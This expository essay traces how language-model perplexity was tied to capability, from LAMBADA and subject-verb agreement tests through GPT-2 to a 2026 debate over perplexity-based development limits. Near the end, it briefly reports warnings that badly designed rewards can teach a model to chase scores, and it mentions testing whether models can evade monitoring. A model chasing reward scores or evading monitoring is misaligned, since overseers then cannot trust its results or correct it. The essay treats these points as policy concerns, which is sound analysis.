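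Their motivation was that neural networks could write text that made sense only locally. They cite a conversational network from 2015 whose replies were fine individually but contradicted each other. It gave its job as "i'm a lawyer" and then, when asked what it did, answered "i'm a doctor".

The passages come from unpublished novels, so a model cannot draw on other text about the characters. Paperno and colleagues first removed every passage where any of four simple language models gave the last word a probability of at least 0.00175. Next, two people in turn had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. Finally, other people tried to guess it from the last sentence alone, and the passage stayed in the dataset only if ten guesses failed. About one in 25 passages passed the human tests. The dataset has 10,022 passages, averaging 75 words.

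The researchers trained several new models on 203 million words from other novels and tested them on these passages. As a control, they also used 5,000 random passages of the same shape from the same novels. Accuracy is the share of last words that the model ranked first, and perplexity is for the last word only:

| Model | Accuracy, LAMBADA | Accuracy, control | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Perplexity, control |
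|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 0.1% | 19.1% | 3,125 | 285 |
| N-gram model with cache | 0.1% | 19.1% | 768 | 270 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0% | 15.4% | 14,725 | 277 |
| LSTM | 0% | 21.9% | 5,357 | 149 |
| Memory network | 0% | 8.5% | 16,318 | 566 |

The LSTM was the best model on ordinary passages but predicted none of the missing words in the selected ones. Picking a random capitalized word from the passage was right 7.3% of the time. This sometimes works because 48% of the missing words are names, and more than 80% of all the missing words occur earlier in the passage.

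A score of zero exaggerates the weakness of language models, because the selection process removed the passages on which similar models did well. Paperno and colleagues say that standard models were bound to fail by design, and they call their experiments preliminary. The comparison between models is more informative, because the model with the lower perplexity on ordinary passages made worse use of earlier sentences. On ordinary passages, the LSTM had a perplexity of 149, against 270 for the n-gram model with a cache. On LAMBADA, the LSTM's perplexity was 5,357 and the n-gram model's was 768, because the cache raises the probability of words that have already occurred.

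LAMBADA is also a narrower test than "understanding" suggests. In many passages, the model mainly has to work out which person or thing already mentioned the final word refers to. Others require more, such as guessing "coffee" from a description of a breakfast that doesn't mention it. *Universal Transformers* (2018) distinguishes two ways of running the test, as language modeling or as reading comprehension. In the reading-comprehension version used in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019), the model chooses only among the words in the passage, which leaves far fewer options but rules out answers such as "coffee".

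Later language models did far better on LAMBADA. The largest GPT-2 reached 63.24% in 2019, compared with an estimated 86% for people, according to *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*. GPT-3 reached about the human level in 2020 when its prompt included a few completed passages.

### Subject and verb

Subject-verb agreement in English provides a test with a clear right answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used such sentences to test whether LSTMs learn sentence structure or only which words tend to occur together.

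"Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies" used about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs, 9% for training and 90% for testing. It trained LSTMs with only 50 units on different tasks. One predicted whether the coming verb was singular or plural, another judged whether a complete sentence was grammatical, and a third was an ordinary language model. The language model passed the test on a sentence if it gave the correct form of the verb, such as "are", a higher probability than the incorrect one, such as "is".

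| What the LSTM learned to do | Errors on all test sentences |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the verb is singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.5% |
| Predict singular or plural from the common nouns alone | 4.2% |
| Predict the next word | 6.78% |

Most sentences are easy because the subject is close to the verb and no other noun intervenes. Even so, the language model made eight times as many errors as the network trained to predict whether the verb was singular or plural, and more than a network that saw only the common nouns. In the hardest sentences, which had several attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number), it did worse than random guessing because it matched the verb to the wrong nouns.

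The network trained on singular and plural was wrong only 17.6% of the time with four attractors, so an LSTM of this size could learn most of the rule. It still depended heavily on small grammatical words. In sentences with one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause ("the landmarks that this article lists here are") and 25% when the word was missing.

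Predicting every word is much harder for a network with 50 units than choosing between two answers, so Linzen and colleagues repeated the test with Google's LSTM, the network with a perplexity of 30.0 on the One Billion Word benchmark. It has more than 300 times as many units as their own language model. In a sample of 500 sentences with one attractor, Google's model chose the wrong verb form 28.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the smaller model. The difference is about 20 sentences and could be due to chance. With four attractors, Google's model did worse than a rule that always chooses the singular.

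Errors of this kind barely affect perplexity, so a model can learn an important rule of grammar without visibly improving its score. As a hypothetical example, suppose a verb follows an attractor once in every 250 words, and better grammar doubles the probability of the correct form each time. The model would save one bit on each of these verbs, or 0.004 bits per word on average. Its perplexity would fall only from 30.0 to 29.9.

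Linzen and colleagues conclude that language models need direct training on grammar, in addition to predicting words, to learn such dependencies. Their evidence supports this only for the models they tested. They trained their own language model just once, and Google's model had learned from news while the test sentences came from Wikipedia. In 2018 Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues repeated the agreement test and found that LSTM language models do learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity. Google's model had plenty of capacity, so its errors probably had another cause, such as the mismatch between the two kinds of text.

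## The argument from better prediction to broad capability

The networks of 2016 could not reliably match a verb to its subject, and the successes with reviews and name tagging were narrow. A researcher who expected broad capability from larger language models needed an argument that went beyond these results. It has four premises:

1. The loss keeps falling as networks and training texts grow.
2. Past some point, the loss can fall further only if the model captures facts, reasoning and people's intentions.
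3. A model can use what it captures on tasks other than predicting text.
4. Text covers enough of the world for the resulting abilities to be broad.

If all four are true, making language models larger will eventually make them competent at many tasks that nobody built them for. The conclusion no longer follows if any of the four is false. A network could, for instance, keep lowering its loss by memorizing more names from the news without ever learning to reason.

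### Whether the loss keeps falling

The curves fitted in 2017 support the first premise within the range of the experiments. An earlier result shows why the network has to grow with the text. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with 1,500 units and 4.9 million parameters to predict characters. Increasing the training text from about 100 million characters to more than a billion improved its score only from 1.60 to 1.55 BPC on Wikipedia articles, and from 1.48 to 1.47 on the *New York Times*. The network probably had too little capacity to learn more from the extra text. It was not overfitting, since with the larger Wikipedia text it did hardly better on its training text (1.54) than on the test text (1.55). Sutskever and colleagues thought that "brute force alone" might bring better results if someone could train networks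 with millions of units and billions of connections.

The loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, but this limit weakens the argument less than it seems to. If understanding a text helps to predict it, a model must use that understanding to reach the limit.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. The loss falls so slowly on the Baidu curve that reaching the interesting range might cost more than anyone can pay.

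### Cows, milk and meaning

The second premise appears in the introduction to the 2011 paper as two separate claims. One is that reaching the limit of text compression requires an understanding "equivalent to intelligence". Sutskever and colleagues mark this as speculative and credit the phrase to Marcus Hutter's 2006 compression prize. At this limit, the entropy floor, a predictor gives every possible next character its true probability. In an interview transcript, it would give each possible answer the probability that the interviewee would say it. Sampling answers from these probabilities would let someone hold a conversation with the predictor, with answers as sensible as a person's. This makes the claim plausible, but no real model is at the limit.

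The other claim is that a model that is still improving can compress text well by exploiting vocabulary, syntax and shallow associations, such as "milk" often occurring soon after "cow", but that beyond a certain point "any improvement in performance must result from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning".

A few invented examples show how facts, reasoning and intentions could each matter for prediction, though the paper itself does not divide meaning any further. After "The capital of Peru is", a model needs a fact to predict "Lima". After "40 trucks at $20,000 each cost the company a total of", it needs arithmetic to predict "$800,000". In a story, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, and Ben moves them to his coat while she is out. If the story continues "Anna came back to get her keys and looked in the", predicting "drawer" requires keeping track of what Anna believes and wants.

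Sutskever and colleagues cite no experiment for either claim and do not say at what loss the "certain point" lies. One of their own comparisons shows that a model can have a lower loss without being better at tracking structure. On a collection of machine-learning papers, their network scored 1.31 BPC, while PAQ, a compression program that mixes the predictions of many simpler models, scored 1.22. Yet only the network could keep track of an opening bracket. Given "(ABC et al", a string that did not occur in its training text, the network added a year and closed the bracket. Given "ABC et al", it put only the year in brackets, as an academic author would. PAQ's predictions did not depend on whether the first bracket was there.

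Another comparison is more favorable to the argument. The researchers trained the network and a rival method, the sequence memoizer, on Wikipedia, where the network had the lower loss, at 1.60 against 1.66. They then tested both on 500 groups of seven shuffled words from *Anna Karenina*, counting a group as restored if the model gave the correct order a higher probability than any of the other 5,039. The network restored 34% of the groups and the memoizer restored 27%. PAQ had a lower loss than either, but the researchers could not adapt it to the task.

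Defenders of the premise can reply that none of the three systems had reached the point where a model can no longer improve its predictions by learning shallow regularities. That is probably true, but it also means that a lower loss before that point is no proof of understanding, and nobody in the period knew where the point was.

A model can also lower its loss by memorizing, as large networks may have done with the news in the One Billion Word benchmark. Memorizing does not help with situations that no one has described before, so a model that keeps improving on genuinely new text must learn rules that cover many cases, though these may be rules of grammar or style.

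Direct evidence came much later. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues noted that the link between compression and intelligence had received little empirical study despite much discussion. They compared public language models and found that average scores on tests of ability rose almost linearly as compression improved. This supports the argument as a whole more than it supports the second premise, because larger and better-trained models could compress better and score higher even if understanding did very little to reduce the loss.

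### What an average can hide

As with subject-verb agreement, a model's progress on a few important words hardly affects its average loss. Suppose that one word in 100 requires reasoning, and that a model with a perplexity of 30 gives each of these words a probability of 0.01. A better model gives them 0.5 and predicts everything else exactly as before. It saves ln(0.5 / 0.01) = 3.91 nats on each reasoning word, which is 0.039 nats per word over the whole text:

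new perplexity = 30 × e^(−0.039) ≈ 28.8

Someone who drew words according to the old model's probabilities would get one reasoning word in 100 right. With the new model it would be every second one, and perplexity has fallen by 4%. In general, if the probability of a share f of the words rises from p to q, then

new perplexity = old perplexity × (p / q)^f

The result depends heavily on how common the reasoning words are:

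| Share of words that require reasoning | Perplexity after the improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 28.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29.9 |

Learning a newspaper's style alone can lower perplexity by the same amount. Suppose one word in ten depends on the newspaper's conventions, such as whether it writes "percent" or "per cent" and how it introduces a quotation. Raising the probability of these words from 0.40 to 0.60 also lowers perplexity from 30 to 28.8, without improving the model's reasoning.

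Both gains are small by the standards of the period. Doubling the state of Google's LSTM from 1,024 to 2,048 cells lowered perplexity by 9%, more than twice as much as either. On the One Billion Word benchmark, perplexity fell from 67.6 for the 5-gram to 30.0 for the best single LSTM. That fall is as large as 21 gains of the size in the reasoning example combined, but it could have happened without any such gain.

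This arithmetic counts against both reading the records of 2013 to 2017 as proof of better reasoning and dismissing a gain of a few percent as too small to matter.

The example also shows why shallow improvements could come first. The reasoning words account for only 0.046 of the first model's 3.40 nats, or 1.4% of its loss. While easier reductions remain elsewhere, training can lower the loss a great deal without improving the predictions of these words.

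### Putting predictions to use

A model that learns a rule for predicting text does not automatically apply it to other tasks. In the transfer experiments up to 2017, researchers mostly had to train a classifier or tagger on labeled examples before they could use what the network had learned.

In the GPT-2 paper of 2019, Radford and colleagues argued that this extra step might be unnecessary. They describe a task as a probability, P(output | input, task), and point out that the task, input and output can all be written as text. For example, a translation exercise becomes a sequence that contains the instruction "translate to french", an English text and its French translation. The loss on a task is the language-modeling loss counted over only some of the words, so a model with the lowest possible loss on all the words also has the lowest possible loss on the French ones, and can therefore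 translate.

Web pages contain unplanned exercises of this kind. One page in GPT-2's training text quotes a speaker who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds "somewhat better in French", as "parfum", so predicting "parfum" there means translating a word.

The argument holds exactly only at the lowest possible loss, which no model reaches. Radford and colleagues acknowledge this and treat how closely training can approach that loss as the practical question. In their preliminary experiments with tasks written out as text, sufficiently large models learned to perform several of them, but much more slowly than with direct training. Because the loss is averaged over all the text, and translations make up a tiny share of web text, a model can also come very close to the lowest loss and still translate badly.

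GPT-2's results made the third premise much more credible. On CoQA, which tests reading comprehension with questions about a document, it scored an F1 of 55 out of 100. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without training on any of the test's more than 127,000 examples.

GPT-2's results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a final word that depends on the whole passage, show that a model's loss does not determine how much of its knowledge users can access. GPT-2 at first predicted 52.66% of the words correctly. Most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. When the researchers ruled out very common words such as "the", accuracy rose to 63.24%, although the model and its loss had not changed.

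Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman had raised a deeper doubt in their 2016 essay "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People". They argued that such machines need causal models, which explain how things work and let them imagine what would happen if something changed. They also stressed that people learn from very few examples. Their main cases came from handwriting and video games. One network had learned Atari games from more than 900 hours of play per game, while the human player it was compared with had practiced for about two.

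Language models are open to both criticisms. Ordinary reports that mention a falling barometer are more likely to mention a storm, and a model can learn this by association. But if a character in a story pushes the needle down by hand, no storm follows, and predicting the next sentence requires some grasp of causes. Texts about repairs, experiments and failed tricks contain many such cases, so a model can lower its loss by learning causes, but only slightly, for the same reason as in the reasoning example.

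Language models and people differ more plainly in the number of examples they learn from. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 18 years to read the One Billion Word training text once, and Google's large LSTM went through it about 100 times. This criticism applies less to later models. GPT-3, as OpenAI describes it, could learn a task from a few examples in its input, but it acquired this ability only by training on far more text than anyone could read.

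### Text and the sensory world

Graves wrote in 2013 that it seemed "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine that had never been exposed to the sensory world, although he thought a larger network or more data might make its samples more realistic. He was commenting on a long sample of imitation Wikipedia that the enwik8 network had written. The network closed its brackets and tags correctly, but the sample made no sense beyond short phrases. One sentence reads "Besides these markets (notably a son of humor)." Missiles appear throughout because the last complete article in the training text was about intercontinental ballistic missiles.

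One reply is that writers do have senses, and what they perceive shapes what they write. The enwik8 text includes an article on albedo, the share of light a surface reflects. It lists albedos of up to 90% for fresh snow and about 7% for the Moon, and warns that dark clothes in summer raise the risk of heatstroke more than white ones. A model could learn from passages like these that dark surfaces heat up in the sun, and use this to predict a text about car seats or roofs. It would still miss whatever people rarely put into words, such as how firmly to grip a wet glass.

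The remark held for only about six years as a forecast about the quality of generated text. GPT-2 learned from text alone, and OpenAI calls it arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. The remark can also mean that words don't refer to anything for a machine without perception. Better text cannot refute that claim, but the argument from prediction requires only that a model can use words correctly on many tasks.

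The fourth premise also depends on which text a model is trained on. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that producing human-like text could serve as a single measure of intellectual competence across a huge range of domains. This is far more plausible for text from the web than for the benchmark texts of 2013 to 2017. A training set of a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* contains very little chemistry and hardly any jokes. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected more than 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes of text, by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had found worth sharing. They wanted the text to cover as many subjects as possible so that it would contain demonstrations of as many tasks as possible.

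### GPT-2 on the One Billion Word benchmark

If a lower perplexity on the standard benchmark always meant a more capable model, Google's LSTM of 2016 would have been more capable than GPT-2. Its perplexity on One Billion Word was 30.0 and GPT-2's was 42.2, a difference of 0.49 bits per word. The LSTM knew only single sentences of news, while GPT-2 could answer questions about a document it had never seen. The results for all four sizes of GPT-2 help to explain the contradiction:

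| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, One Billion Word | Accuracy, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | | 67.6 | |
| Google's LSTM | 1.04 billion | 30.0 | |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 117 million | 75.2 | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, second version | 345 million | 55.7 | 55.5% |
| GPT-2, third version | 762 million | 44.6 | 60.1% |
| GPT-2, largest version | 1.54 billion | 42.2 | 63.2% |

Unlike the LSTM, GPT-2 had not trained on the benchmark, and the shuffled sentences left most of its 1,024-token context unused. It also had to predict preprocessing artifacts that are rare on web pages, such as punctuation marks and contractions split off from their words. Radford and colleagues removed as many of these artifacts as they could with a reversible conversion, and reported that such conversions improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

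The smallest version had a perplexity of 75.2 on the benchmark, worse than the 67.6 of the 5-gram, which is a table of counts. Yet the smallest version predicted 46% of the final words in LAMBADA, on which the n-gram models of 2016 had scored 0.1%. LAMBADA's selection process put n-gram models at a disadvantage, but even so, the two perplexities don't show which model could follow a story.

Across the four versions of GPT-2, all trained on the same web text, perplexity and LAMBADA accuracy improved together. Perplexity is an unreliable way to compare the capability of models trained on different text, because a score on any text reflects familiarity with that kind of text as well as general ability.

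### Loss as a yardstick in 2026

By November 2026, the argument had become the basis of a policy proposal. Writing for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

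Pachocki links the loss of OpenAI's models, which the post calls log-perplexity, to what the models could do:

| Log-perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | Further abilities that Pachocki cannot predict |

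This list puts numbers on the second premise, but only in hindsight. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The list gives developers reason to expect something new at a lower loss, but they cannot use it to work out what to prepare for.

Pachocki names four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test data, and perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, and the entropy floor is unknown. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is consistent with perplexity being an average over words, because once a model predicts the easy words well, further improvement must come from the difficult ones.

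In December, Kaplan agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to it as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards, for example for solving problems. Kaplan set the losses against an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

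| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A ban on models with losses below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

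The figures also partly support Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the extended reasoning that o1 and o3 had learned through reinforcement learning, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. However, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at an equal loss, so capability can rise a long way without a change in loss. Pachocki regards later training as a way to bring out abilities that a pretrained model already has. The index is not enough to determine whether he is right or whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

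According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from sources other than lower loss. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

IT之家 reports that Kaplan also warned that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A limit on pretraining could also push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score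 does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts people's writing well gives a high probability to a popular mistake.

None of these losses is comparable to a One Billion Word score. OpenAI measured its losses on the company's internal code. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1 per token, while Google's LSTM scored 30.0 per word. The difference does not measure ten years of progress, because a token is usually shorter than a word and code follows stricter patterns than news. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 look worse on this code than their general abilities would justify, because of what they were trained on. The OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

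## What researchers of 2013 to 2017 said the gains meant

Sutskever and colleagues argued in 2011 that predicting text well requires understanding it, but the best-known papers that later set perplexity records mostly did not use this argument. In those papers, researchers wrote that better language models would improve speech recognition and translation, or called them a step toward understanding language. In 2017 OpenAI went further and suggested that large predictive models generally learn things useful for other tasks. None of these researchers described lower perplexity as a route to general intelligence, and Mikolov, an early builder of recurrent language models, was looking for one elsewhere.

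### Speech recognition, translation and products

Chelba and colleagues began their 2013 paper by listing speech recognition, machine translation, spelling correction and touch-screen keyboards as uses for language models. They ended it by describing a 35% fall in perplexity as large enough to "hope for significant improvements in various applications". They made no claim about understanding or intelligence, and they did not measure how the lower perplexity affected any application. Williams and colleagues supplied some evidence of a practical benefit two years later, when their largest networks removed 18% of the word errors in transcripts of talks.

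Hestness and colleagues also wrote with products in mind. They write that deep learning advances through better designs, larger training sets and more computation. New designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", but a learning curve shows in advance what more data and computation will bring. For speech recognition, the exponent of their curve was −0.299. A company whose recognizer follows this curve can expect to remove 19% of its errors by doubling the training data, and to halve them with about ten times as much data. It can then decide whether the extra recordings are worth their price.

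Of the four fields Hestness and colleagues tested, language modeling improved least with more data. Doubling the data removed 19% of the errors in image classification and 8.5% in translation, but lowered the loss of a word-level language model by only 4.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the loss on text cannot come close to zero as an error rate can. Still, they concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. They considered the possible gains "immense" if someone could make the curve of loss against data steeper, which none of the changes they tried had done.

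They also had advice for chip designers. Some hardware gains speed by calculating less precisely, which causes more errors. If the extra speed allows training on more data, the learning curve shows how much data would make up for those errors. A speech recognizer whose error rate rises by 20% needs 1.2^(1/0.299), or about 1.8 times as much data, to return to its earlier rate. A word model whose loss rises by 20% needs 1.2^(1/0.0656), or about 16 times as much.

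The difference from the 2011 argument is clearest in what reaching the entropy floor would mean. Sutskever and colleagues had speculated that a predictor at this limit would need an understanding equivalent to intelligence. Hestness and colleagues wrote that an application whose model reached it "might be considered 'solved'", and that only more informative data could improve it further. They were writing about photographs and speech as well as text, which may explain part of the difference, since researchers did not think that labeling photographs perfectly would amount to general intelligence.

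### Understanding language

Jozefowicz and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2016, when they called language modeling "crucial towards language understanding". They argued that a model which gives sentences the right probabilities has to encode grammar and also absorbs some of the knowledge in its training text. Such a model can recognize a sentence that is grammatical but unlikely. For example, "the mayor cut the ribbon" and "the ribbon cut the mayor" are both grammatical, but a model needs some knowledge of mayors and ribbons to judge the first more probable. The researchers expected this ability to help with answering questions, translating and summarizing.

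"Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" (2016) cited networks trained on film subtitles as evidence that language models extract knowledge. These networks could answer simple questions about the colors of objects or about people. One was a conversational network built by Oriol Vinyals, a co-author of the paper, and Quoc Le. Paperno and colleagues cited the same network for contradicting itself about its job.

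The experiments in the 2016 paper measured perplexity and did not test understanding. The researchers printed sentences generated by their ten averaged LSTMs and wrote that the high quality was no surprise "given the perplexities attained". The sentences read like news, but one places Hever Castle, which is in Kent, England, on Long Beach, and another reports that coffee and cacao products "can do no harm on the body". The samples look somewhat better than the model's typical output because the researchers had discarded short and politically incorrect ones.

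Jozefowicz and colleagues were careful about linking perplexity to usefulness, writing that a better language model improves the application that contains it "often (although not always)". They were more confident that a very good model of human language would require a large network and therefore a large amount of text. They attributed recent advances in deep learning to a similar leap in scale.

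Their main example was ImageNet, which had made much larger vision networks possible. The comparison supports expecting rapid progress in language modeling more than it supports expecting broad capability, because the vision networks of the time recognized objects and supplied useful features for other image tasks but did little outside vision.

### Features that other tasks can use

In their 2017 paper on product reviews, Radford and colleagues noted that labeled examples are expensive and unlabeled text is plentiful, but that training on unlabeled text does not directly teach a network what a later task requires. Earlier attempts, such as Skip-thought, had given disappointing results. Radford and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small to keep the details that matter and that the training text was too unlike the test text. Skip-thought had learned from novels, for example,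 but researchers tested it on opinions about consumer goods.

They therefore chose a very large corpus that resembled the intended task. They passed over the Penn Treebank and enwik8 because scores on them depended mainly on preventing overfitting.

They therefore did not base their conclusion on the benchmark records. They did use prediction scores to choose the network, training smaller candidates for one pass through the reviews and comparing how well each one predicted text. This choice assumed that the candidates that predicted better would also produce better features, but they did not report whether this was true.

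The success of the sentiment unit led them to conclude that language modeling, with no change to the training objective, was "sufficient to learn high-quality representations". They did not determine why the network had stored sentiment in a single unit. One possibility was that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of reviews. Another was that an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may encourage the network to give a concept its own unit.

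In the same paper, Radford and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a product review. They suggested overcoming this with a wider mix of training texts, better designs and larger networks.

OpenAI's researchers made a broader claim in the accompanying blog post of April 6, 2017. They were very surprised by the sentiment unit and believed it reflected "a general property of certain large neural networks" that predict the next step in their inputs. They suggested that a network trained to predict the next frame of a video might learn features for recognizing objects, scenes and actions. Of the documents from the period discussed here, this post came closest to the later idea that large-scale prediction is a general method of learning.

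In the post, "general" means that the property holds across many kinds of network and data, with each network learning features suited to its own data. It does not mean that one network would become competent at many different tasks. The evidence for even this narrower claim was thin, since it came mainly from one network and one collection of reviews. The post also attributes the property only to "certain" networks, without specifying which. OpenAI acknowledged that the phenomenon remained "more mysterious than clear".

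In the post, OpenAI listed scaling up as one of several next steps and expected it to improve performance on sentiment analysis and similar tasks. OpenAI also wanted to try networks that work on several time scales, to help with long documents, and to check whether a broader collection of text would give equally good features for broader subjects. It later trained GPT-2 on varied web text, in line with the last suggestion.

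### Karpathy's samples and Goldberg's counts

Most people can judge a page of generated text more easily than a perplexity score. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict characters in several kinds of text and published samples of their output, along with the code. The networks were small compared with the models that set records on the One Billion Word benchmark. The largest that Karpathy describes, trained on Linux source code, had about 10 million parameters.

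| Training text | Size | What the samples got right | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by the investor Paul Graham | 1 MB | Spelling of common words, punctuation, numbered notes | Sentences without a clear meaning |
| Shakespeare's works | 4.4 MB | Speakers' names, layout, archaic style | Speeches that lead nowhere |
| Wikipedia source files (enwik8) | 96 MB | Links, headings, correctly nested tags | Invented facts and web addresses |
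| Source file of a book on algebraic geometry | 16 MB | Layout of theorems and proofs | A proof that ends as a lemma |
| Source code of the Linux operating system | 474 MB | Indentation, brackets, comments | Variables that the code never defines |

Karpathy also printed samples from different stages of training on *War and Peace*. After 100 weight updates, the network wrote jumbled letters broken up by spaces. Quotation marks and periods appeared after 300 updates, short words such as "we" and "his" after 500, and correctly spelled names after about 2,000. Themes that extend over several words came much later. This order is consistent with a network learning shallow regularities first, but it does not show that the network goes on to learn meaning.

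Karpathy also made an early observation about size in the post. The network closed a proof as a lemma, probably because it had lost the information about how the passage began, and he noticed that such mistakes became less common with "larger/better models". He gave no counts and did not separate size from other improvements.

Karpathy then examined individual cells in the networks and found that about 5% had an understandable function, such as staying active between an opening and a closing quotation mark. The network had learned to keep track of quotations without being programmed to, because this helps to predict the next character. Radford and colleagues later described their sentiment unit as a scaled-up example of the same phenomenon. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li were more reserved, and wrote that the source of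 these networks' performance and their shortcomings "remain poorly understood".

Readers who discussed Karpathy's post online disagreed about whether it meant that human-level AI was near. Karpathy did not say that it was, but he expected recurrent networks to become a "critical component to intelligent systems". He mentioned that a recurrent network with the right weights can in principle carry out any computation, but told readers not to read too much into this. He also considered it a serious limitation that the networks were "not inductive", meaning that they memorized sequences extremely well but did not always generalize correctly.

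Goldberg, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, replied that most readers were impressed for the wrong reasons. He generated text with an n-gram model that counts characters instead of words. After "ello", for instance, the next character in Shakespeare is usually a space, a punctuation mark or the "w" of "mellow". The program looks up the last n characters, draws the next one at random in proportion to how often it followed them in the training text, then repeats from one character further on. It takes about 30 lines of code. Goldberg ran it on Karpathy's Shakespeare file with histories of different lengths. The output was poor with two characters, read like English with four, and was passable Shakespeare with seven or ten, in Goldberg's view as good as the network's.

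Goldberg's program could produce samples that look as good as the network's without being nearly as good at predicting new text. Many ten-character histories have only one continuation in the training text, and after those the program can only copy. If this were true of nine histories in ten, the program would copy nine characters, on average, between one real choice and the next, so its samples would contain long pieces of real Shakespeare. Its perplexity would also be infinite on almost any new text, because Goldberg used no smoothing.

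This weakness supports Goldberg's main point that convincing English is poor evidence of what a model has learned. He was impressed by the LSTM's Linux samples, however, because correct indentation and nesting depend on brackets that may have opened hundreds of characters earlier, far outside a short history. When he trained the counting program on the Linux code, ten characters of history gave "pretty much junk". With twenty, the output looked much better, but the program still could not keep brackets and indentation in order. He could have added a rule to track brackets, but that would have taken human thought, and the LSTM had apparently learned to track them without help.

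He added the condition that Karpathy had not picked unusually good samples. Sutskever and colleagues had reported in 2011 that a recurrent network keeps track of brackets, which makes the result more credible. But balancing brackets falls far short of writing a useful program. The network was trained only on the text of programs, not on what happens when a computer runs them, so nobody could tell from these samples how much it might have learned with better information.

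### Mikolov's other route to machine intelligence

Six months after Karpathy's post, *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) set out a plan for building a machine that could learn new concepts as fast as a person with similar knowledge. The plan does not rely on making recurrent language models larger. Mikolov's opinion carries particular weight because he had helped establish these models and had co-authored the One Billion Word paper.

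The three researchers, all at Facebook, agreed with part of the argument from prediction. They pointed out that people have written down a very large share of what they know, from mathematics to cooking, so a machine that mastered language would have access to most human knowledge. This is close to the premise that text covers enough of the world. But they disagreed with the argument's account of how a machine could master language.

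In their plan, a program called the Learner exchanges messages with a Teacher and a simulated world, both of which follow scripts. The Teacher sets tasks and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The first tasks are simple, such as finding an apple. Later ones, such as finding an apple and two bananas and bringing them home, combine earlier skills. A good Learner can already search, pick things up, count and return home, so it should manage the new task after a single example. The Teacher could then name the whole sequence "prepare breakfast", and the Learner would store it as a new skill. After this training, people would take over from the scripted Teacher.

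Mikolov and colleagues believed that existing methods could not learn in this way because they had no long-term memory for skills. A network might store data, but not procedures that it could call up and combine. As an example, they cited a recurrent network to which Joulin and Mikolov had added a simple memory. It could learn to repeat a sequence backward but not forward, although a person who understands one task easily understands the other.

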